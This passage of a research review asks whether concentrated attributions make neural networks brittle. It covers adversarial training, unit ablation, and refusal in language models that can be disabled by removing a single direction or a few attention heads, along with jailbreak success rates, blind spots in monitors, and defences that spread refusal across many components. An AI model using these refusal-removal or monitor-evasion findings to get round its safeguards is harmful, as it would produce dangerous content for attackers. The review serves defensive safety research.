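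A linear model with the score Σ wᵢxᵢ shows why this happens. The most harmful attack moves each pixel by ε in the direction that hurts, which changes the score by ε Σ |wᵢ|. Each weight therefore adds to the harm in proportion to its size. Chalasani and colleagues show that training tends to shrink a feature's weight toward 0 if its association with the right label is weaker than ε. Strong features keep their weights, so fewer features share the credit.

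Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the explanation to two-layer networks. They study an objective closely related to adversarial training, in the limit of many neurons, much data and a shrinking ε. In that limit, training selects from the most accurate classifiers one that minimises the average of Σ |∂f/∂xᵢ| (the sum of the absolute slopes of the output f with respect to the pixels) plus a measure of the network's complexity. Penalties on absolute values are well known to push many small terms to 0.

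This theory separates resistance to attack from concentration. In a linear model, the worst-case change depends on the sum of the absolute weights, not on how evenly they are spread. Weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 are exactly as vulnerable to such an attack as four weights of 0.25. Random noise is different. If each pixel gets independent noise with variance σ², the variance of the score is

σ² Σ wᵢ² = σ² (Σ |wᵢ|)² × Herfindahl index of the weights.

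For a fixed total, noise therefore does the least harm when the weights are equal. Chen, Dong and Xie (2023) also prove this in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*. Hiding the most important pixel also does the least harm when the weights are equal. If every pixel has the value 1, hiding that pixel lowers the concentrated model's score by 0.6 and the other model's by 0.25.

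### Hiding the important pixels

Duan, Chen and colleagues were the first to treat this concentration as a weakness, in *Inequality phenomenon in l∞-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats*. They found that a few pixels dominate the predictions of adversarially trained models, and that covering those pixels or adding noise to them easily causes mistakes.

Chen and colleagues measured the trade-off in image classifiers. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, adversarial training raised the Gini index from 0.633 to 0.936 for integrated gradients and from 0.544 to 0.933 for plain gradients. They also trained a third model adversarially, with an added term that keeps its gradients pointing in similar directions to those of a normally trained model. The error rates below are for images with patches over the most important pixels, and appear to count only images that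 the model classified correctly without patches.

| Images and training | Gini index, plain gradients | Accuracy under adversarial attack | Errors, white patches | Errors, black patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, normal | 0.544 | 0% | 13.7% | 17.6% |
| ImageNet-100, adversarial | 0.933 | 33.3% | 40.8% | 32.3% |
| ImageNet-100, adversarial with aligned gradients | 0.694 | 31.2% | 24.2% | 18.0% |
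| CIFAR-100, normal | 0.530 | 0% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 0.666 | 24.6% | 40.9% | 40.5% |

On ImageNet-100, adversarial training made the model more resistant to small changes across the image but more vulnerable to patches. The third model is better evidence that concentration partly explains this vulnerability. Aligning the gradients spread the credit more evenly and greatly reduced the errors caused by patches, while accuracy under attack fell by only about 2 points.

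On CIFAR-100, which has much smaller images, adversarial training again concentrated the credit, but this time the model made fewer errors with patches than the normal one. Chen and colleagues suggest that evenness matters less when there are fewer pixels, and that the change in concentration was also smaller. Training on images with random blocks missing worked even better, cutting errors with black patches on CIFAR-100 from 40.5% to 12.6%, although the Gini index stayed almost the same.

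With moderate random noise over whole ImageNet-100 images, the error rate was 66% for the normal model, 38% for the adversarially trained one and 24% for the one with aligned gradients. The adversarially trained model was therefore more robust than the normal one, despite being the most concentrated. This may be because adversarial training had reduced the sum of the absolute gradients by 98%, which can outweigh a higher Herfindahl index in the formula for noise. With stronger noise, the normal model did better. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its higher confidence, which averaged 97% on images it classified correctly, compared with 77% for the adversarially trained model.

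More recent studies find that adversarial training doesn't always concentrate credit. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirmed the effect on small images. But *Smaller is Better* (2025) tested models for vehicles and found that adversarial training made attributions noisier unless the attacks used in training were strong. Removing parts of the network concentrated attributions more reliably.

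The result can also depend on the scale of measurement. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The researchers measured which parts of an image mattered when matching it to a person's brain activity. Across individual pixels, importance was spread almost evenly in every version, with entropy close to its maximum. It was more concentrated in the adversarially trained versions only after the researchers merged neighbouring pixels into larger blocks.

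### Damage inside a network

Ablation studies test what happens when a network loses internal units. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed units from image classifiers in random order and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. They describe networks that lost accuracy quickly as more reliant on single directions.

Networks that had memorised random labels were much more sensitive to this damage than networks trained on the true labels. The pattern also held among networks trained on the same true labels. Across 192 models trained with various settings, the area under the curve of accuracy during removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. Models chosen by this area were on average 1 percentage point less accurate than the best available.

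Morcos and colleagues explain "reliance on single directions" by suggesting that a network that memorises needs more of its capacity, so it uses more units, and a random removal is more likely to hit one that matters. Despite the phrase, this is closer to spread-out reliance than to concentrated reliance. Such a network resembles an AND game with many players, where credit is shared widely and almost any loss does harm.

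Dixit and colleagues' results on digit classifiers fit this reasoning. The networks with concentrated shares could do without most of their neurons, but losing the top 40 harmed them more than it did the networks with more even shares. Concentration can therefore make a network less vulnerable to random damage but more vulnerable to someone who knows which units to remove.

Morcos and colleagues also tested *dropout*, which switches off random units during training and might be expected to prevent reliance on any one of them. Networks trained with dropout to memorise random labels kept their accuracy until the fraction of units removed exceeded the fraction dropped in training, then lost it quickly. Morcos and colleagues suggest that such a network stores just enough copies of each piece of information to withstand the dropout used in training. It would look robust in a test that removed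 only one unit at a time.

Overall accuracy can also hide large losses on individual classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, responded to the claim by Morcos and colleagues that units active mainly for one class are no more important than others. They removed single units from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

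In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units, when removed, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, while removing random units had almost no effect. Removing units that responded mainly to one class tended to cause the largest drops in accuracy on a single class, but not in overall accuracy.

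The two studies are compatible, because a network can rely on many units across all its tasks while each task depends on a few. Researchers should therefore measure concentration separately for each behaviour. A rare but important behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request, could disappear with hardly any change in a model's average score.

### Internal features of language models

Very little of this evidence tests whether concentration over internal features predicts brittleness. Lee divided credit among database columns, and the adversarial training studies divided it among pixels. Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues removed internal units and measured the damage, but they didn't calculate how concentrated the credit was. Dixit and colleagues compared the damage with the concentration of credit, but only in small networks with two kinds of training.

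Evidence from individual cases in language models is mixed. Removing the single dominant expert from Mixtral clearly lowered its accuracy, but GPT-2 small still works without its name mover heads because other heads compensate.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) is the closest test on SAE features. Elimadi continued training copies of GPT-2 small on the same billion tokens, one normally and the others adversarially. The attacks made small changes to the token vectors. An attack raised the prediction loss by 0.36 in the most robust model, compared with 1.64 in the normal one. Both models still solved more than 99% of the indirect object identification (IOI) prompts.

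Elimadi trained an SAE of the same size on each model and used attribution patching to score the features for IOI.

| | Normal model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on the relevant tokens | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| Features needed for 50% of the attribution | 48 | 43 |
| Features needed for 90% | 343 | 276 |
| Features needed for 90%, as a share of those active | 21.3% | 23.1% |

The robust model's credit is concentrated in fewer features, but those features make up a slightly larger fraction of its active features. Whether robustness goes with more or less concentration therefore depends on the measure. If relying on fewer features made a model more brittle, the robust model should have been easier to attack, but it was much harder. This doesn't show that concentration protects a model, since adversarial training could have caused the concentration and the robustness separately.

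Elimadi also measured concentration over the connections between heads and MLP layers, and the result was again mixed. To recover 70% of the behaviour, the normal model needed about 500 connections and the robust one about 1,000. To recover 95%, the normal model needed about 16,000 and the robust one about 2,000. The normal model therefore has a small core of connections that accounts for most of the behaviour and a long tail of weak contributors, so it looks more concentrated than the robust model at 70% recovery and less concentrated at 95%.

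These comparisons concern attacks on the input. As a limited test of internal damage, Elimadi set each active feature to 0 in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The difference between the two models on IOI was inconsistent and reversed direction in one of the three SAE training runs.

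## Whether concentrated reliance predicts misuse

Brittleness becomes a misuse problem when it affects a safety behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime. Some users try to get around a chat model's trained refusals with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make the model comply. Anyone with the model's weights can also interfere with its activations directly. If refusal depends on a few components, an attacker may need to disrupt only those.

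Concentration could also help an attacker switch on a harmful behaviour, if one feature governs that behaviour and the attacker finds it. This risk doesn't depend on how concentrated refusal is, since a model could spread refusal over hundreds of attention heads and still have a single feature that makes it abusive.

### When one feature governs a harmful behaviour

OpenAI's "provocative" feature made a well-behaved model give more misaligned answers, so a single feature can substantially increase bad behaviour. But developers can also monitor or suppress such a feature. If the behaviour came from hundreds of weak features instead, it would be harder to trigger with one change, but also harder to detect and stop.

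Which side benefits more depends on who can access the activations. A company that runs a model on its own servers can read and change them, while its users can only send prompts. Once the weights are public, an attacker can amplify the feature and turn off any monitor.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) gives an example of suppression in models that take both images and text. The defence removes a direction associated with successful jailbreaks. Taking the direction from a different dataset changed the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer by at most 1.7 percentage points. A direction found with one category of harm also protected against four others. This suggests that many jailbreaks shift activations in a similar way, though not that a single feature produces the harmful answers.

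A monitor can catch an attack only if the signal it reads survives that attack. *Minionese* (2026) describes earlier research in which models still represented a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed their refusal, so a monitor could have caught the attack. However, *HARC* (2026) found that one jailbreak left the harmfulness signal active and suppressed the refusal signal, another did the reverse, and a third suppressed both. A monitor that reads only one of these signals will therefore miss some attacks.

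### Refusal in a small number of heads

Much of the concern about concentrated safety behaviour goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In each chat model tested, removing one direction from the activations sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. But refusal can be concentrated in one direction without being concentrated in a few attention heads, because the residual stream adds the heads' outputs together and a single direction can carry the combined output of many.

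Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, scored each attention head in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by the size of its output along the refusal direction. They then switched off the highest-scoring heads and had another model judge the answers to 50 harmful requests. Switching off a moderate number of heads substantially increased harmful answers. Llama-3, for example, began to answer harmful requests after losing 50 of its 1,024 heads. In Llama-2, some heads ranked near the top for every request.

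They then trained the models to spread refusal across more heads. The training data included 256 harmful instructions with each model's own responses. While a model trained on these, each head had a 50% chance of being switched off, so the model couldn't depend on any particular one. All heads stayed on for harmless instructions, to preserve general ability. After this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as high-scoring heads were removed.

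The retrained models also resisted four kinds of automated jailbreak much better. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after training.

| Model | Genetic search | Hierarchical genetic search | Optimised suffix | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
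| Qwen-2 | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

The models lost little general ability. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, three models lost 0.8 to 1.2 points and Qwen-2 gained 0.1. The largest loss on any of seven tests was 2.5 points, for Llama-2 on science questions. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose only for Llama-2, from 79% to 81%, and fell slightly for the other three models.

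### Did spreading refusal make the difference?

These results show that the training worked, but not that it worked by spreading refusal over more heads. Huang and colleagues don't report results for the same training without head dropout, so the extra refusal training could account for much of the improvement.

*No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did include such a control, although it studied MLP neurons instead of heads. During training, its method switches off the neurons that contribute most to refusal, along with a random selection of the rest. In Qwen2.5-7B, an attack that disabled safety-related neurons originally succeeded on 279 of 313 harmful requests. The full method reduced this to 9, while ordinary fine-tuning and the partial versions of the method reduced it to between 21 and 38. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore achieved at least 89% of the full method's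 reduction.

Training could also make refusal stronger without making it more even. Suppose that heads add to a refusal signal and the model refuses whenever the total is at least 2. In model X, one head contributes 6 and ten others contribute 0.4 each, for a total of 10. In model Y, ten heads contribute 0.3 each, for a total of 3. Removing the four largest contributors leaves X with 2.8 and Y with 1.8, so X still refuses but Y complies. A jailbreak that halves every contribution also makes Y comply but not X. Yet the top-1 share is 60% in X and only 10% in Y, so a prediction based on concentration would wrongly identify X as the easier model to misuse.

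The head score uses absolute values, so a head that pushes against refusal can score as high as one that supports it. The score also relies on a single refusal direction, which Huang and colleagues recalculated after training. If the retrained model refuses partly through other directions, the score may miss the heads that now matter most. Removing the highest-scoring heads would then do little, even if refusal still depended on only a few heads. Removal could also have little effect if backup heads compensated for the ones removed.

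Huang and colleagues also found that jailbreaks lowered the combined score of the eight highest-scoring heads, and they conclude that attacks exploit concentration. But any successful jailbreak has to weaken refusal, and the top eight would show the same drop if the jailbreak weakened the signal equally in every head.

### Training models to refuse in several ways

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) provides better evidence that redundancy itself helps. The method finds a direction that controls refusal, then trains the model to refuse with that direction removed. It repeats this ten times, each time removing all the directions found so far. Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell from 28.4% to 1.6%.

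A variant of the method removed only the newest direction at each step, so the model could keep relying on earlier ones. In Gemma-2 2B, jailbreaks succeeded about five times as often against this variant as against the full method. In Llama-3 8B, removing all ten directions raised the success rate of plain harmful requests to 97% with the variant, but only to 1% with the full method. Both versions used the same data, so extra practice at refusing can't explain the difference.

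The method didn't detect all of the redundancy, however. In Llama-3 8B, the last five directions were hardly active on harmful requests, and the model still refused after losing all ten. Coalson and Hong suggest that it had learned to refuse in ways that a search for single directions can't detect. A concentration score based on those ten directions would miss whatever was still producing the refusals.

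*Latent adversarial training* did almost as well without trying to create redundancy. It disturbs a model's internal activations during training so that the model learns to behave safely despite the disturbance. In the same comparison, it reduced the average success rate to 2.1%, which was not significantly different from 1.6%. Its main disadvantage was that the models complied with 78% of harmless requests, compared with 89%.

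Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* that latent adversarial training can concentrate refusal. They compared three versions of Llama-2 7B by measuring how much of the variation in the difference between harmful and harmless requests lay along the strongest direction, then removed each version's own refusal direction.

| Training | Share of variation along the strongest direction | Requests refused after removal |
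|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 17% |
| Standard safety training | 49% | 20% |
| Adversarial training on token vectors | 44% | 38% |

The more concentrated versions refused less after the removal, as the first claim predicts, although the difference between 17% and 20% is within the margin of error. But in Coalson and Hong's experiments, latent adversarial training reduced the jailbreak success rate on Llama-2 7B from 14.2% to 1.3%. Concentration may therefore make refusal easier to remove by altering the model's internals without making it easier to bypass with a prompt. The two papers appear to use different versions of the training, so this remains to be tested in a single model.

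Protection can also depend on which internal units the training spreads refusal across. Xie and colleagues' method made Qwen2.5-7B highly resistant to the loss of neurons, but removing the model's refusal direction still bypassed refusal on 289 of 313 requests, compared with 299 before training. Refusal can evidently become less dependent on particular neurons while still depending on one direction. In Llama-3.2 3B, however, the same method reduced the number of successful direction-removal attacks from 133 to 17.

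Other groups have developed similar defences. *Mask2Shield* (2026) switches off the main safety neurons during training. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) updates the list of important neurons as training proceeds, because refusal may come to depend on new ones. It reports near-zero success rates for six attacks on three models.

### Is refusal really one direction?

Later studies found that refusal is less concentrated than the original result suggested. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified sets of up to five perpendicular directions in every model it tested. Each direction controls refusal, and so does any mixture of them with positive weights.

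Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of harmful, incomplete and impossible requests. The refusal directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. Using sparse autoencoders, they found a core of features shared across categories, plus others that affected the style of the refusal.

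Having several refusal directions doesn't necessarily make a model safer. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, most of those refusals disappeared, while 30% to 50% of refusals in categories unrelated to safety remained. Coalson and Hong found that removing one direction disabled refusal in four ordinary chat models. If the directions were independent backups, as in an OR game, removing one would have little effect. They may instead be different ways of influencing the same later computation.

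One reason for the concentration may be that refusals tend to begin with the same words. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, using a measure called *stable rank*. Each harmful prompt's activation differs from the average harmless activation, and stable rank is the total squared size of these differences divided by the part along the strongest direction. This is 1 divided by a top-1 share. It equals 1 if all the differences lie along one direction, and 4 if they are spread equally over four.

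Labunets trained versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words. Labunets stopped training each version once it refused at least 60% of the questions, so that all of them started from similar refusal rates. Versions trained on more varied first words tended to have a higher stable rank and to lose fewer refusals when the main direction was removed.

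Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a concentration score predicts how easily refusal fails. But it used five versions of one small model, and the attack closely matches the score, since removing one direction should do less when the signal is spread over several. Labunets didn't test removing several directions, and doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence.

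*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) tested training on longer refusals as a defence. Removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rates of ordinary models by 70 to 80 percentage points, but models trained on longer refusals still refused more than 90% of the time. The training lowered MMLU scores by 0.5% to 1.3%. The attack damaged the general abilities of the trained models more than those of ordinary models, which would make the altered models less useful to an attacker.

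A model that stops refusing harmful requests doesn't always give harmful answers. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing refusal-related features from one layer of Gemma-2 9B reduced explicit refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. The model deflected another 15% of requests, for example by changing the subject, and neither refused nor deflected the remaining 10%. Huang and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen, which gave vague, confused replies to 46% of requests after losing 200 heads.

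### What a predictive test would need

Most of these studies use training that could change both concentration and robustness, then measure the two together. To test prediction, researchers would calculate the concentration score before measuring misuse, in models that differ for reasons other than such training. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, compared only three models and found that the one with the most widely distributed safety heads was the hardest to attack. They call this an observation, not a law.

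Researchers would have to fix every part of the score in advance, including the behaviour, the type of component, the baseline, the prompts and the formula. Otherwise they could choose whichever version fit the results.

The test also needs many models. With only four, a score unrelated to misuse has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them perfectly. The models should have had the same safety training, because better training could lower both concentration and misuse without one causing the other.

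A suitable set of models already exists. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 150 one-billion-parameter models. They trained three models on each of 25 datasets, then safety-trained two copies of each model, changing only the order of the examples. They fixed their predictions before each experiment and published the models and the judge's labels for their responses.

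The models varied in how often jailbreaks got past their refusals. The training data accounted for 49% of this variation, separate runs on the same data for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. So about half of the variation was between models with the same data and the same safety training, and researchers could test whether a concentration score explains any of that half.

The 150 models are not all independent, however. If each of the 75 original training runs counts as one independent case, a study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.32 between concentration and misuse. If only the 25 data collections count as independent, the correlation would have to be about 0.54 for the same chance of detection.

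Researchers should use several varied attacks and choose them without reference to the score. An attack that targets high-scoring heads would make a score based on heads look predictive, even if it didn't predict other kinds of misuse. A single strong jailbreak isn't enough, because the best one often differs between models. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates and found that two models from different runs on the same data had the same best template in only 27% of pairs. Their labels record whether a model refused, so a test of misuse would also have to judge whether the answers were harmful.

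A concentration score is useful only if it also improves on predictions of misuse from simpler measures, such as the overall strength of the refusal signal. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) gave Llama-2 models different personas and measured how far their activations lay along the refusal direction. This measure correlated with the attack success rate at 0.95 to 0.98, although the reported p-values imply that there were only about five personas.

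If the score passed, researchers could try it on larger models with different safety training. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) provides an outcome measure that doesn't depend on any internal score. Across the systems it tested, jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Researchers could calculate concentration only for systems whose weights they can access. Since these systems also differ in their safety training, a correlation could show that the score helps predict misuse, but not that concentration causes it.
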